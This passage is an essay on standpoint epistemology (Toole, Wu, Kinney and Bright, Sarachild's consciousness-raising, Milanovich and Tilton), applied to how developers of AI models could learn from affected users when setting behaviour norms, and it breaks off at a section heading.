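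Group membership is a good enough proxy for experience when nearly every member has had the relevant experience, few outsiders have, and the members who come forward resemble the rest. Wheelchair users' experience of stairs comes close to meeting these conditions. Using a proxy is also defensible when asking people directly would be expensive or dangerous. For example, a controlling partner might read a recruitment form that mentions him. An organiser can tolerate a poor proxy when mistakes would do little harm, as in early interviews about the problems people have had with an assistant. She should want something better before she lets a panel choose between two norms, particularly if the choice depends on why a harm happens or what would prevent it.

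The bloggers say their method does not justify complete deference, though they leave open whether there are moral reasons for something closer to it. As far as knowledge goes, the proxy only helps the organiser decide whom to approach. After a short conversation she will know something about what the person has lived through and how much they have thought about it, and she can rely on that instead.

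## The inversion thesis: what a marginalised position tends to give

An organiser who knows what someone has lived through still has to work out which questions that experience helps answer. The inversion thesis applies only to questions about people's own marginalisation. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole 2023) explains what it means to be better placed to answer such a question.

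### More evidence, or more skill with it

Toole starts from a puzzle about disagreement. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Both have seen the bill, both are sober, and each has been right as often as the other. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers on that question because they have equally strong evidence and are equally competent at assessing it. If one friend has drunk too much wine to do the sum, or guesses without looking at the bill, she is no longer a peer, and the other has good reason to trust his own answer.

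Toole defines epistemic advantage using the same two features. A person is advantaged on a question if she has more relevant evidence or is more competent with that evidence. Few people object to the claim that weather forecasters, mechanics or oncologists have this kind of advantage. Toole concludes that critics of standpoint theory dispute whether a marginalised position can produce an epistemic advantage, not the idea of an advantage.

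In one of her examples, a city hires a contractor to make a block accessible to disabled people. The contractor may be the expert on drainage and the budget, but a disabled resident may still know better where people get stuck.

The "or" in the definition causes some trouble, because two people can each have an advantage over the other if one has more evidence on a question and the other is more competent with it. Toole introduces the two conditions as ways of being more likely to be right, so it seems best to read each as helping when the other is equal. When people differ on both, we have to work out which matters more.

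To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI assistant sometimes tells women who describe a controlling partner to be more accommodating. It does this in either 60% or 20% of such conversations, and at the start the two rates are equally likely. People accept whichever rate better fits what they have seen.

A tester at the company who has seen one conversation will guess the high rate if the assistant gave that advice and the low rate if it didn't. She will be right 60% of the time if the high rate is true and 80% of the time if the low rate is true, for an average of 70%. A user who has had ten such conversations should guess the high rate if she got that advice in four or more of them, and she will be right about 91% of the time.

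Suppose another user has also had ten conversations, but she believes her partner when he calls her difficult. Half the time when the assistant tells her to be more accommodating, she takes it as fair comment and doesn't count it. If she otherwise reasons in the same way, she will be right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than the tester who saw a single conversation, because the way she reads her extra evidence cancels its benefit.

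The tester could run ten conversations herself and know as well as the first user how often the assistant says something. She could also run a thousand, so the company can overtake its users on this question whenever it checks. But she can't learn from any number of test conversations what happens when a partner picks up the phone and reads the reply.

### Where the advantage might come from

The simplest suggestion is that marginalised people encounter the harm more often. Toole's example is that sexism may be more apparent to someone who is used to experiencing it. Some polling fits this. Kinney and Bright, in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, cite a 2016 Pew Research Center poll in which 88% of Black Americans, but only 50% of white Americans, believed that the police treat Black people less fairly than white people. They also cite research supporting the majority view among Black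 respondents, including a 2021 study in which officers took a harsher tone with Black drivers than with white ones.

On this question, then, Black Americans were probably right more often. This is a tendency, as the inversion thesis says, since half of the white respondents agreed with most Black respondents, and about one in eight Black respondents did not. The poll doesn't show why the groups differ. Many Black respondents may have relied on what relatives had told them, or followed the news more closely because it concerned them.

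That second possibility has itself been suggested as a source of advantage, because people who are vulnerable to a harm have a stronger motive to understand it. A woman whose evening depends on her partner's mood will study what sets him off, while a tester who is curious about the same thing can stop at the end of the workday. But the woman's motive is to get through the evening, and for that she may need to predict her partner very well without explaining him at all. Her motive can also work against understanding, since someone who can't afford to leave has some reason not to conclude that she should. Toole reports a warning from the philosopher Lidal Dror that marginalised people may have "motivational epistemic disadvantages", or be especially subject to ideology.

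The most famous suggestion is that oppressed people have to understand two points of view. In 1903 the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois described the "double consciousness" of Black Americans, who learned to see themselves through the eyes of others as well as their own. The writer bell hooks said that Black people in the small Kentucky town where she grew up studied and understood both the centre and the margin. Collins's "outsiders within" were in the same position. A Black domestic worker had to know how her white employers saw the world, including how they saw her, because she might lose her job if she misjudged their mood. They risked very little by misjudging hers, so they could get by without knowing how she saw the world.

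How well this applies to AI depends on how much a user has to lose. Someone who wants a chat assistant to take her seriously may learn to leave out certain details or write in a different style, and so find out what the assistant treats as normal. Unlike the domestic worker, though, she can usually leave. She would be under more pressure to learn this if a landlord or a benefits office made her use the assistant to get something she needed.

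The philosopher Quill Kukla suggests that people's social position trains them to notice certain features of a situation. Kukla calls this habit, which people acquire through training or long experience, a "second nature". A woman who has heard for years that she is oversensitive may catch the same message when an AI assistant politely suggests that she reflect on her own reactions, while a colleague without that history might find the suggestion tactful.

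By Toole's definition, this is an advantage in competence, because the two women read the same sentence and one gets more from it. Toole expects such habits to be fairly specific, so that people who experience a pattern of oppression along one axis become likely to notice other instances along that axis. An organiser therefore shouldn't assume that someone who is quick to notice sexism will be equally quick to notice that a reply assumes the reader can see. A habit of noticing can also produce false alarms. It counts as competence only if it makes the person right more often, which one would have to check by comparing her readings with something else.

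Toole allows that people may get these habits and double perspectives automatically from their position. But she denies that epistemic privilege is automatic, because she thinks it requires consciousness-raising, which she compares to a doctor's training.

### Could an outsider catch up?

Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to have an advantage, but he thinks it is contingent. They usually have more of the relevant evidence and more motivation to understand it, and an outsider could in theory get both. An advantage *in principle* would come from the experience of oppression itself, so outsiders could never have it.

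Dror's main argument adapts a well-known thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Walter and Mossner (2026) set out the argument in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* in order to criticise it. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows all the science of colour vision but has never seen red. When she sees it, she seems to learn something new. Dror imagines Jane, a white activist who knows practically everything one can know about anti-Black oppression in the United States without being Black, from the statistics to the history. Jane doesn't know how it feels to be oppressed as a Black person. Dror grants this, but he doesn't think the experience would do much to improve her understanding of how racism operates, because most claims about oppression are about how people are treated, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

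Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends partly on feelings. If the question is how it feels to read a particular reply on the night after an argument, the woman who has been through it knows something that Jane cannot learn in a library. He thinks such claims are a small minority. He even says that social scientists and historians who do systematic research are best placed to understand social marginalisation. If so, privileged people are often to blame for not knowing.

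Much of what Jane has read must come from Black people who described what had happened to them, or from researchers who asked. So even if Dror is right that an outsider could learn it all, somebody has to supply the evidence first. A developer who has not done this reading, and is dealing with a harm that nobody has written about yet, knows much less than Jane. Toole's claim that marginalisation is necessary for the advantages of a marginalised position seems to contradict Dror, but they may only disagree about what counts as an advantage. A person may need to be in the position to have certain experiences, while other people can still learn a great deal from her account of them.

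Owusu's *Advantage From Adversity* goes further than Toole, arguing that marginalised people have some advantages because of their social location alone, before any consciousness-raising. Owusu calls these advantages "in-principle" because they come with the position itself, which is not how Dror uses the phrase. Owusu accepts that people outside the position can gain epistemic advantages too. The advantages of marginalised people are also defeasible, meaning that something else can cancel them. The woman who has adopted her partner's explanation of their quarrels might be an example.

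That makes Owusu's view much weaker than the automatic privilege thesis, which did not allow for such a woman. For Owusu, the advantages are mainly a reason to begin with the marginalised layperson when learning about marginalisation, rather than a reason for deference. A developer who followed this advice would interview women who had never joined a group or read any feminist theory, and would do so early, without treating their answers as final.

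Walter and Mossner think the whole debate has left out emotion. They distinguish two claims. On the weak version, feelings make it easier to gain knowledge about oppression that someone else could also gain by detached reasoning. On the strong version, some of that knowledge is itself emotional, so nobody can fully gain it by reasoning alone.

The argument for the weak claim uses Alison Jaggar's idea of "outlaw emotions", feelings that don't match what a person thinks she ought to feel. A woman who receives a sexist compliment may believe she should be flattered but feel uneasy. Her unease alerts her that something is wrong before she believes it is. This seems plausible, and it is useful in practice. A woman who thinks she is difficult may agree with every sentence of the assistant's advice and still feel slightly worse after reading it. If a rating guideline asks her only whether the advice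 was helpful, she will probably say yes.

The strong claim is harder to establish. Walter and Mossner cite Julia Serano, who recounts that before her transition she already knew, in a thin sense, that women face discrimination. She fully understood what it was like to experience it only when men began to treat her as a woman, with fury in their faces. They also borrow the philosopher Peter Goldie's example of someone who judges from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous, then slips, hears the ice crack, and thinks of the same danger with fear. Goldie argues that the content of his thought has changed, even though he has discovered no new danger, and that he has not merely added a feeling to the old thought.

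That may be so, but the man on the ice doesn't know more about where it will break because of this, and Dror's claim was about the workings of oppression. Walter and Mossner admit that emotional knowledge might be irreducible without being superior, and that Jane can have emotions too. So they also attack Dror's assumption that feelings rarely help to make claims about oppression true. They say the same comment or touch may be sexual harassment or flirtation, depending on how its target experiences it. If many other forms of oppression are like this, Dror's exception is much larger than he thinks.

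That would be a good reason to ask the target, but not to think that only she can know. If she says the comment humiliated her, a listener who believes her now knows the missing fact. The listener may not know what the humiliation was like, and may be less inclined to do anything about it. Walter and Mossner's case seems strongest on this last point. They cite philosophers who think that a person without the relevant feelings can learn to apply words such as "offensive" correctly and still not see why it matters. A team that has only read a summary of the complaints might well be in that position.

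### When one group doesn't listen

Standpoint theorists usually attribute the epistemic advantage of marginalised groups to their experiences of oppression. In *Those Who Know Better*, Wu (2023) uses a computer simulation to show that a group could gain an advantage merely because another group ignores what it says.

In the simulation, a number of agents all choose between the same two options, A and B. They know that A succeeds half the time and that B is either a little better or a little worse, but they don't know which. Wu sets B to be the better option. The options could be an old drug and a new one, or two explanations of why a company keeps hiring the same kind of person.

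Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, agents who are more than 50% confident try B and the rest try A. They try their chosen option a fixed number of times, share the results and adjust their confidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose B would succeed 60% of the time if it were better and 40% if it were worse. An agent who is 70% confident tries B once and succeeds. Her new confidence is

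$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.78$$

Trying A teaches her nothing, because she already knows how often A succeeds. So if early bad luck with B pushes everyone to 50% or below, they all switch to A, nobody produces any more evidence about B, and the mistake becomes permanent.

Wu then divides the agents into a marginalised group, whose members learn from everybody's results, and a dominant group, whose members learn only from each other's. Wu bases this asymmetry on studies and testimony. In Meera Deo's study of American law professors, for instance, most of the women in the sample had experienced some form of silencing, harassment or bias, and one had counted more than ten occasions when colleagues ignored a suggestion she made in a meeting and then praised a man for repeating it. Marginalised people can seldom ignore the dominant group without harm to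 themselves.

Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with 3 to 18 agents, of whom between a sixth and two thirds were marginalised. The marginalised agents reached the truth about B more often and faster than the dominant agents, and chose B more often along the way.

The marginalised agents did better partly because they had more information. But they also did better than members of a community in which everyone listened to everyone, who received just as many results. When early results for B are bad, a community that shares everything may abandon it at once. In the divided community, the dominant agents see fewer of these results, so some of them keep trying B for longer. The marginalised agents see the later results and can correct their mistake. They benefit from the variety of options that others are still testing, not from special insight of their own.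 *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong 2024) compares diversity and advantage as two separate causal theories.

To see how much the extra information mattered, Wu also tried networks in which agents mostly talk to their own group. With 18 agents, six of them marginalised, an 80% chance of a link within a group and a 40% chance across groups, agents in both groups learn from 9.8 sources on average, counting themselves. The marginalised group still reached the truth more often, but generally took longer. In another variation, the dominant group gave the marginalised group's results less weight instead of ignoring them. Both groups then always reached the same belief, and the marginalised group reached it sooner.

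This is not an argument for ignoring people. In the main version of the simulation, the community as a whole reached the truth less often and more slowly than one in which everybody listened, and the dominant group also did worse.

Wu claims only to have found one way in which the inversion thesis could come true. The simulated marginalised group resembles a real one only in that others ignore it while it pays attention to them. No agent has been misled by bad ideology, and all of them interpret results perfectly, so in Toole's terms the advantage consists entirely of evidence. The agents all face the same question, which needn't have anything to do with oppression. The result is therefore broader than the inversion thesis as stated here, and would apply equally to any ignored group, even one of cranks, that read everything and updated sensibly.

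For AI norms, the most important assumption in Wu's model is that the marginalised group sees the dominant group's results. In a commentary on Wu's post for the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman points out that the model doesn't apply to a group that is shut out of education and so never sees that evidence. Wu agrees, and thinks this is a reason not to assume that the most marginalised people must have the best knowledge.

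Affected users can read a developer's published specification, but usually not the conversation logs or internal tests behind it. The developer can read the complaints that users post in public. Wu notes that if the dominant group keeps its evidence private while still learning from everyone else's, the two groups swap places in the model and the dominant group gets the advantage. Wu has a similar result about industrial scientists, who can learn more often and faster by withholding their findings while reading what academics publish.

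On this model, a company that studies its users' complaints and keeps its own tests private would have better knowledge than its users, while one that ignores the complaints and publishes its tests would have worse knowledge than they do. Most developers probably fall between the two, and their position may vary from user to user. A large business customer's complaint is likely to reach the people who write the norms, but a complaint in a small online forum for survivors of abuse may not reach anyone at the company.

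### When ignorance seems safer

Wu's dominant agents don't take in what others tell them, and the model doesn't explain why. Kinney and Bright offer a possible reason that requires neither hostility nor faulty reasoning. They argue that a cautious person in a privileged position can sometimes rationally refuse free information about that privilege.

On the standard theory of rational choice, this can't happen. People should choose whatever has the highest expected value, and a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that such people never have a reason to refuse free evidence. Kinney and Bright use a different theory, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, on which rational people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. To value an option under this theory, list its possible outcomes from worst to best. Start with the worst one, then add each improvement on it, multiplied by a weighted version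 of the probability of doing at least that well:

$$REV(a) = V(a,s_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} R\Big(\sum_{j=i}^{n} P(s_j)\Big)\big(V(a,s_i) - V(a,s_{i-1})\big)$$

Here *V* is the value of option *a* in each state of the world, *P* is how likely the person thinks that state is, and *R* is the person's attitude to risk. If *R* leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. Kinney and Bright use an *R* that squares them, so a half chance counts as a quarter and the person is cautious.

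Their example is John, a white man who needs to take a train. He can buy a ticket for 50 dollars or borrow his roommate's pass, which is free unless a conductor looks closely and fines him 250 dollars. He thinks there is a 20% chance that conductors are biased in favour of white passengers. If they are, he has a 10% chance of close scrutiny, and if they aren't, 50%. His overall chance of close scrutiny is 42%, so borrowing the pass has an expected cost of 105 dollars, and he plans to buy the ticket.

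Suppose John could find out for free whether the conductors are biased. If they are, he would borrow the pass, at an expected cost of 25 dollars. If they aren't, he would buy the ticket. Knowing would lower his expected cost from 50 dollars to 45, so someone who cares only about expected value would pay up to 5 dollars to find out.

The cautious John sees it differently. If he finds out, there is a 2% chance that he learns of the bias, borrows the pass and pays the fine anyway. There is an 80% chance that he buys the ticket and an 18% chance that he travels free. So he has a 98% chance of doing better than the fine, and the formula gives

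$$-250 + 0.98^2 \times 200 + 0.18^2 \times 50 \approx -56.3$$

If he doesn't find out, he buys the ticket and loses exactly 50. He would therefore pay up to 6.30 dollars not to be told, because he fears that accurate information will tempt him into a gamble that then goes wrong.

Kinney and Bright compare him with Kelly, a person of colour with the same finances and caution. Kelly can expect enough scrutiny that using the borrowed pass would be a bad idea whether or not the conductors are biased. She will buy a ticket either way, so she has nothing to fear from finding out whether they are. The two could therefore end up knowing different things about the railway, even though neither is cleverer or better motivated.

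Kinney and Bright call this a possible explanation. They would want experiments in which people turn down free information because it might justify a riskier choice, and evidence that members of elite groups overestimate their own chances of getting into trouble, as John does. Criminologists have found that people who have never broken the law tend to overestimate the chance of punishment, but Kinney and Bright know of no study on whether elite groups overestimate it more than others do.

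The argument also depends on how risk-averse John is. In *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, Yong keeps the same numbers but makes John only slightly risk-averse, by raising probabilities to the power of 1.1 instead of squaring them. Finding out then has a value of about −46.8, compared with −50 for not finding out, so John would rather know.

A developer might resemble John in some ways. Suppose an assistant gives women with controlling partners a bland reply that does a little harm each time. A more direct reply would usually be better but would occasionally lead to a disaster. If research showed that the direct reply was mostly safe, the company would be tempted to adopt it, and would then be at fault for some of the disasters. A cautious manager might therefore prefer not to commission the research.

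But John takes one train, whereas a norm applies to a very large number of conversations. If John were choosing for a thousand journeys and learned that the conductors were biased, his fines would average close to 25 dollars a journey. He would then face a 20% chance of losing about 25 and an 80% chance of losing 50, which is worth −49 a journey under the same squared weighting, so he would want to know. A company that cares about average results therefore has less reason, on this argument, to avoid the evidence than an individual has. The argument fits a company better if it mainly fears a single scandal, or if one employee would take the blame for one.

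Timing also affects whether someone prefers to learn. Yong changes John's story so that he must decide whether to step in when one passenger racially abuses another, and supposes that John has only a 50% chance of ever facing this scene. Even with the stronger caution that Kinney and Bright gave him, John now prefers to learn, with a value of −36.6 for learning and −37.5 for not learning. If the same holds for a developer, its staff would be more willing to hear from affected users while a norm is still a vague possibility than in the week when they have to choose one.

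## The achievement thesis: how a standpoint is gained through consciousness-raising

A woman with a controlling partner can know a lot about him without knowing why she has always blamed herself for their quarrels. The inversion thesis covers what she knows about him. The achievement thesis, which holds that people have to struggle for a standpoint, concerns her beliefs about herself and where they came from. Through that struggle, people come to understand, among other things, how their position and other people's power shaped what they used to believe.

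Toole illustrates the difference with sexism at work. A woman may notice sexism because she has experienced a lot of it. It takes more for her to see that sexism also affects how colleagues receive what she tells them, or how she approaches a research question.

This matters because more experience doesn't correct a bad way of interpreting it. In the earlier invented case, an assistant tells women with controlling partners to be more accommodating in either 60% or 20% of conversations. A user who believes her partner, and so overlooks half of the instances, guesses the right rate about 67% of the time after ten conversations but only about 61% after twenty. If the true rate is 60%, she notices the advice in only about 30% of her conversations, which looks more like 20% than 60%, so further conversations tend to make her surer of the wrong answer. If she worked out why she overlooks those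 instances and began to notice them, she would guess right about 97% of the time after the same twenty conversations.

### What the groups did

In the late 1960s, women's liberation groups in the United States developed a method for this kind of work, called consciousness-raising. In *Consciousness-Raising*, which grew out of a 1973 talk to flight attendants, Kathie Sarachild describes how it began in New York Radical Women, one of the first of these groups. The members were planning their first public action when one of them, Ann Forer, said they had a lot more to do to raise their own consciousness. For example, she said, men didn't find a woman's real self attractive, so women played dumb, stayed agreeable, dieted, and went without glasses they needed. Sarachild had already read and thought a good deal about the oppression of women, but she realized she could still learn from this.

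At the next meeting the group argued about how to go on. Peggy Dobbins wanted to study the literature on biological differences between the sexes. Sarachild thought this would be a waste of time, because opponents could answer every study with another one and nobody could identify the natural differences until men and women lived under equal conditions. The group decided to take up topics such as childhood, jobs and motherhood, read whatever seemed useful, and test both the books and their own generalisations against their experience. Forer suggested asking, for every topic, who or what had an interest in keeping things this way.

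Sarachild presented an outline of the method at a national conference near Chicago in November 1968. Most groups used some variation on it, according to Freedman (2013), in *A New Era of Consciousness Raising*. The outline itself, which Sarachild published as *A Program for Feminist Consciousness-Raising*, might take a group several months to work through. It goes roughly like this:

1. Each woman recalls bitter experiences and says how she felt about them then and how she feels now.
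2. The group goes round the room with a key question on one topic. Members also speak in no set order and cross-examine each other.
3. They look for a common root, especially where different women have had opposite feelings and experiences.
4. They ask why they have avoided seeing it.
5. They build a theory from the answers, act on it in public, and start other groups.

Going round the room kept the discussion on the subject and brought in the experience of as many women as possible. For the fourth step, which is the least familiar, Sarachild listed ways in which women avoid facing their situation, such as blaming themselves, making excuses for the oppressor, or believing that they have found a personal solution that needs no wider change. She thought women often had understandable reasons for this. A woman who saw her situation clearly might feel that her past was wasted, and one who talked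 about it might lose her partner or her job if word got out. So the group was to examine the facts of its members' lives to decide which fears were justified, and to arrange its meetings so that women could take part in relative safety.

Some groups worked differently. The Women's Collective's *Consciousness-Raising*, a set of guidelines that feminists in Connecticut wrote in the early 1970s, recommends groups of no more than about eight, a neutral meeting place and babysitting nearby. If some women talked too much, every member could get a few poker chips and throw one into the middle whenever she spoke. No leader was to decide the content. Members were to talk about their own experience, avoid criticism and advice, and ask questions only to clarify, since questions might put pressure on someone. They were also to keep these meetings separate from action, whereas Sarachild saw consciousness-raising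 as a continuing source of ideas for action.

The disagreement over questioning affects the value of the results. A woman who fears judgment will probably say more in the Connecticut group. But nobody there can press her on whether the same thing happened under a different boss, or whether something else might explain it, so the group is less likely to discover that a generalisation is wrong. The Connecticut women did say that anyone could change their guidelines. By 1973 Sarachild had lost patience with rule-making altogether, and complained that self-appointed experts were circulating rules as if they were the original programme. She said that what mattered was whether a group produced insight.

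Many people on the left thought consciousness-raising was therapy. Library of America (2021) describes how staff at the civil rights organisation SCEF dismissed it as "navel-gazing". Carol Hanisch, who belonged to Sarachild's group, answered one of them in an internal memo that became famous as "The Personal Is Political". Sarachild replied that everybody agreed equal pay was a political question, but when women looked at housework, childcare and sex to work out why they weren't getting it, people told them these were private problems. This seems a good reply, because a topic can be political even when the evidence about it comes from people's home lives.

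Another criticism, which is harder to answer, comes from a feminist critic whose views appear in Encyc's *Consciousness raising*. The critic called the practice the movement's most successful organising tool, but thought that its emphasis on personal experience concealed "prior political and philosophical assumptions". Sarachild compared the method with the way seventeenth-century scientists studied nature instead of books, but she also says that the programme began among women who all considered themselves radicals and who assumed that most women were like them. Such a group can find out that a theory doesn't fit its own members' lives by checking it against them, but it is badly placed to find out that the theory doesn't fit other people's lives.

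### Naming sexual harassment

The women who compared notes about sexual harassment before it had a name already had plenty of experience of it. A hypothetical example set in an office shows what comparing notes could add to that experience.

Three secretaries have trouble with their managers. The first secretary's manager comments on her body. The second enjoyed similar comments until she turned down a dinner and lost a promotion. The third left a good job because her manager kept touching her. Each woman knows exactly what her manager said or did and how it affected her, and no researcher knows this. But the first laughs at the comments because she thinks she must have encouraged them, the second thinks she had bad luck, and the third told everyone she left because the journey was too long.

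Suppose the women meet, and someone asks each of them whether she has ever left a job or avoided someone at work, and what reason she gave. The third woman admits that the journey was an excuse. Through further questions, they learn that the second woman's predecessor also left suddenly. One woman had enjoyed the comments and another had been embarrassed by them, so the common feature must be that each man could promote or dismiss the woman he was bothering, rather than how the women felt. When somebody asks who has an interest in their silence, the managers and the firm are obvious answers.

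By now the women know of a pattern and have a theory about its cause. Naming the pattern groups remarks, touching and threats together, so a woman who has met only with remarks can see how they relate to the rest. With a name, the three can also ask other women about the pattern and count the answers, or complain of it to an employer or a court. The name also makes them notice the words they had been using. "Flirting" and "misunderstanding" describe something between two individuals and leave out which of them could sack the other. Once the women see that these words had kept them from asking the right question, they understand something about how they formed their own beliefs, as well as something about managers.

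Outsiders can learn the term quickly, but Toole doesn't think that is enough. Two people who both have the concept of sexual harassment may watch the same incident, and one may see harassment while the other sees harmless flirtation. Toole thinks the second person may lack the skill to interpret the incident because patriarchy still affects what they notice. Similarly, a rating guideline for an AI system could clearly define a controlling partner, and a reviewer who had read the definition might still approve a reply that describes one partner rationing the other's money as a disagreement about budgeting.

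### Consciousness-raising as training

Toole compares consciousness-raising with the training that makes someone an expert. She follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman in thinking that experts know more about their field and also have the skill to answer new questions in it. In her example, a doctor and a patient read the same file, which records anxiety, a raised heart rate and a flushed face. The patient thinks of panic attacks, and the doctor infers high blood pressure. Training gave the doctor more concepts that help with noticing evidence, as well as practice in drawing conclusions from it.

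She thinks consciousness-raising gives people both. Someone who learns the concept of colourism, prejudice against darker skin, including among people of the same race, may notice for the first time that lighter-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than darker-skinned ones. Someone who has stopped believing the usual excuses for oppression will reason better about the evidence she already had.

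Toole distinguishes a standpoint from a social identity in reply to the objection that anyone with the time and motivation can train as a doctor, but most people can't take on another identity. She borrows a comparison from the philosopher Catharine Saint-Croix, who points out that having a job as an oncologist doesn't by itself make someone an expert. Living under oppression similarly supplies experience that a person still has to learn to interpret. People who haven't lived under it can get much of the evidence by listening and observing, and can learn to interpret it too. Toole concludes that consciousness-raising is necessary and sufficient for epistemic privilege, and that membership of a marginalised group is neither.

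She contrasts Crasnow's view that marginalisation is necessary but not sufficient for epistemic privilege with the philosopher Maureen Linker's view that it is neither. Linker says this is because members of a marginalised group may not know its history or identify with it, and non-members can earn the privilege.

| | Is marginalisation necessary for epistemic privilege? | Is it sufficient? | What else does a person need? |
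|---|---|---|---|
| Crasnow | Yes | No | Awareness of the social and political factors that maintain the status quo |
| Linker | No | No | To earn the privilege, whether or not she is a member |
| Toole | No | No | Consciousness-raising, which is also enough |

Toole suspects that Crasnow is talking about the advantages of a position rather than about a standpoint. Crasnow's remark comes from a discussion of Collins's "outsider within", and only a Black woman can have that experience. So marginalisation may be necessary for those advantages but not for a standpoint. This can't be quite right, because Toole also says that everyone who occupies a marginalised standpoint has an epistemic advantage, and that must include outsiders who have achieved one. Her closing version, that marginalisation may be necessary for *some* advantages, avoids the problem.

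I find the claim that consciousness-raising is sufficient for gaining a standpoint the least convincing part of the achievement thesis. Toole describes it as meeting in groups, identifying what members' experiences have in common, and developing a critical perspective on it. If this describes what people do when they meet, an online forum of incels does it too. They compare their rejections, find a pattern, name a cause and think they have seen through the official story. If consciousness-raising only counts when it frees people from bad ideology, then it is sufficient by definition, but nobody can tell whether a group has done it by observing its meetings.

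The comparison with medicine helps explain how practice could improve someone's judgment. But a doctor who suspects high blood pressure can measure it and eventually see whether the patient gets better. Some insights from consciousness-raising can be tested in much the same way, for example by counting magazine covers. Others, such as a theory of why controlling men are common, are much harder to test in a way that both sides would accept.

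### The wheelchair user's survey

Larson (2026), in *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?*, borrows the philosopher Kai Milanovich's definition of a standpoint as "a political analysis" of one or more social locations. Milanovich uses a case from an earlier paper by Toole to explain what this analysis adds to an advantage.

Elsabeth and Janie study at a college in a tall building. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, so she has to wait for the lift, and she often has to wait for somebody to open the doors on her floor because there are no buttons to open them. When the college sends out an accessibility survey, she answers that the building isn't accessible and suggests specific improvements. Janie doesn't know of any problems and answers that things seem fine to her.

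Elsabeth clearly has an epistemic advantage over Janie on this question, but Milanovich doesn't think Elsabeth has a standpoint, at least on the facts given. Elsabeth learned what she knows by getting around the building, and she could give the college a good answer without understanding how she came to know it or why Janie didn't. Milanovich isn't criticising her. Elsabeth's advantage is enough for a survey that asks where people get stuck.

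Milanovich then describes five things that developing a standpoint might do for Elsabeth, though not every standpoint has to do all of them. Elsabeth would need other people to develop one. The first of the five is *problematising*, which means working out what sort of problem this is. She could ask for door buttons. She could also ask for Braille in the lift, which she doesn't need herself, or decide that the trouble begins with kerbs and public transport, before she reaches the college. Each way of describing the problem would involve different people and call for a different remedy.

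The second is *altering social location*. If Elsabeth hires an assistant, the assistant will meet the same closed doors every day and gradually start to look out for them. Milanovich thinks the assistant learns something this way that Elsabeth's word alone would not teach. The third is *recognising internalised oppression*. Elsabeth may be ashamed of her body and come to see the shame as something her society's ideals have taught her, which would let her reject it.

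The fourth, *identifying material constraints on knowledge*, means seeing how things such as work, money and buildings limit what people know and can imagine. Milanovich's example is that Elsabeth probably wouldn't ask the college to demolish the building and start again, because she knows something about the cost and expects people to dismiss her. I think this example shows a danger as well as a benefit. If affected users already guess what a company will accept, they may suggest only modest changes, and the company may conclude that those would satisfy them. An organiser might want to ask them what they decided not to propose.

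The last function is *building solidarity*. Elsabeth needs a safe and accessible bathroom, and so do many trans and queer people, so she might find unexpected allies. Building solidarity could easily improve an AI norm too. A woman who has left a controlling partner knows that he used to read her conversations. A group that had discussed why this was dangerous might notice that it also happens to teenagers whose parents check their phones and old people whose carers set up their tablets. The developer would then have a reason to write a norm for anyone whose conversations another person might read, which is broader and easier to apply than a norm about controlling men.

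### Whether outsiders can achieve a standpoint

If Elsabeth's assistant can learn to notice closed doors, the assistant can presumably also come to understand why the building is like that. Tilton defends this possibility against an argument that many people find natural:

1. Only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about important matters.
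3. So people in dominant positions face strong limits on what they can know about important matters.

She rejects the conclusion because white women such as Gerda Lerner have understood things about racism that other white feminists missed. So either the first or the second premise must be wrong.

One could weaken the second premise by saying that a standpoint gives a real but minor advantage. Tilton's examples, taken from Quill Kukla, are disabled people's evidence about the limits of building designs and city dwellers' ease in crowds. But people get these advantages with almost no work, so they belong to a position, and calling them a standpoint loses the distinction between the two. One could also say that outsiders can reach the same understanding, but that it counts as a standpoint only when a marginalised person has it. Tilton thinks this is arbitrary, because "standpoint" would no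 longer refer to what makes the difference to knowledge.

Against the first premise, Tilton follows Sandra Harding and Gaile Pohlhaus. Women's lives differ enormously. If a woman can help to develop a feminist standpoint that takes in the experiences of women whose lives are nothing like hers, then people can theorise about experiences they don't share, and men can do it too. A defender of the premise could reply that all women have some experience of sexism, however different, and that men have none. That is a fair point about the analogy, but the defender still has to explain why this experience is indispensable when so many others aren't. The example of men such as John Stuart Mill, whom Tilton also mentions, suggests that it isn't.

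Marginalisation still matters on this view because somebody has to develop the standpoint first. Tilton thinks marginalised people have evidence that others enforce their social role, since they feel the pressure when the role doesn't suit them. They also experience a conflict between the stereotypes of their group and the people they know in it, and they have more reason to do the work of developing a standpoint. Outsiders usually join later and have to start from marginalised people's experiences, because their own can mislead them. Tilton notes that marginalised people sometimes act out a stereotype to fade into the background. A developer who reads conversation logs may be misled in a similar way, since a woman whose partner checks her phone may be writing partly for him.

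How much work an outsider has to do is less clear. The philosopher Mariana Ortega describes "loving, knowing ignorance" in white feminists who read and cite women of color, sincerely want to understand them, and still get them wrong. Her remedy is María Lugones's idea of "world-travelling", which involves living alongside people, learning their language and sharing their activities. Few developers could do this for every group their assistant affects. Tilton thinks a standpoint doesn't require learning what it is like to be someone else, which is what world-travelling offers, and that standpoints come in degrees. People make progress by reading what marginalised people have written, talking with them, and questioning stereotypes and their own assumptions.

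A person could do much of this alone, which is hard to reconcile with Toole's claim that consciousness-raising is necessary, if by that she means meeting in groups. Tilton and Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* describes consciousness-raising more loosely, as unmasking the ideology that structures how people understand themselves and others. On that description, a counsellor might achieve it by listening to her clients for years, without having been a member of such a group.

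### What an ally needs to know

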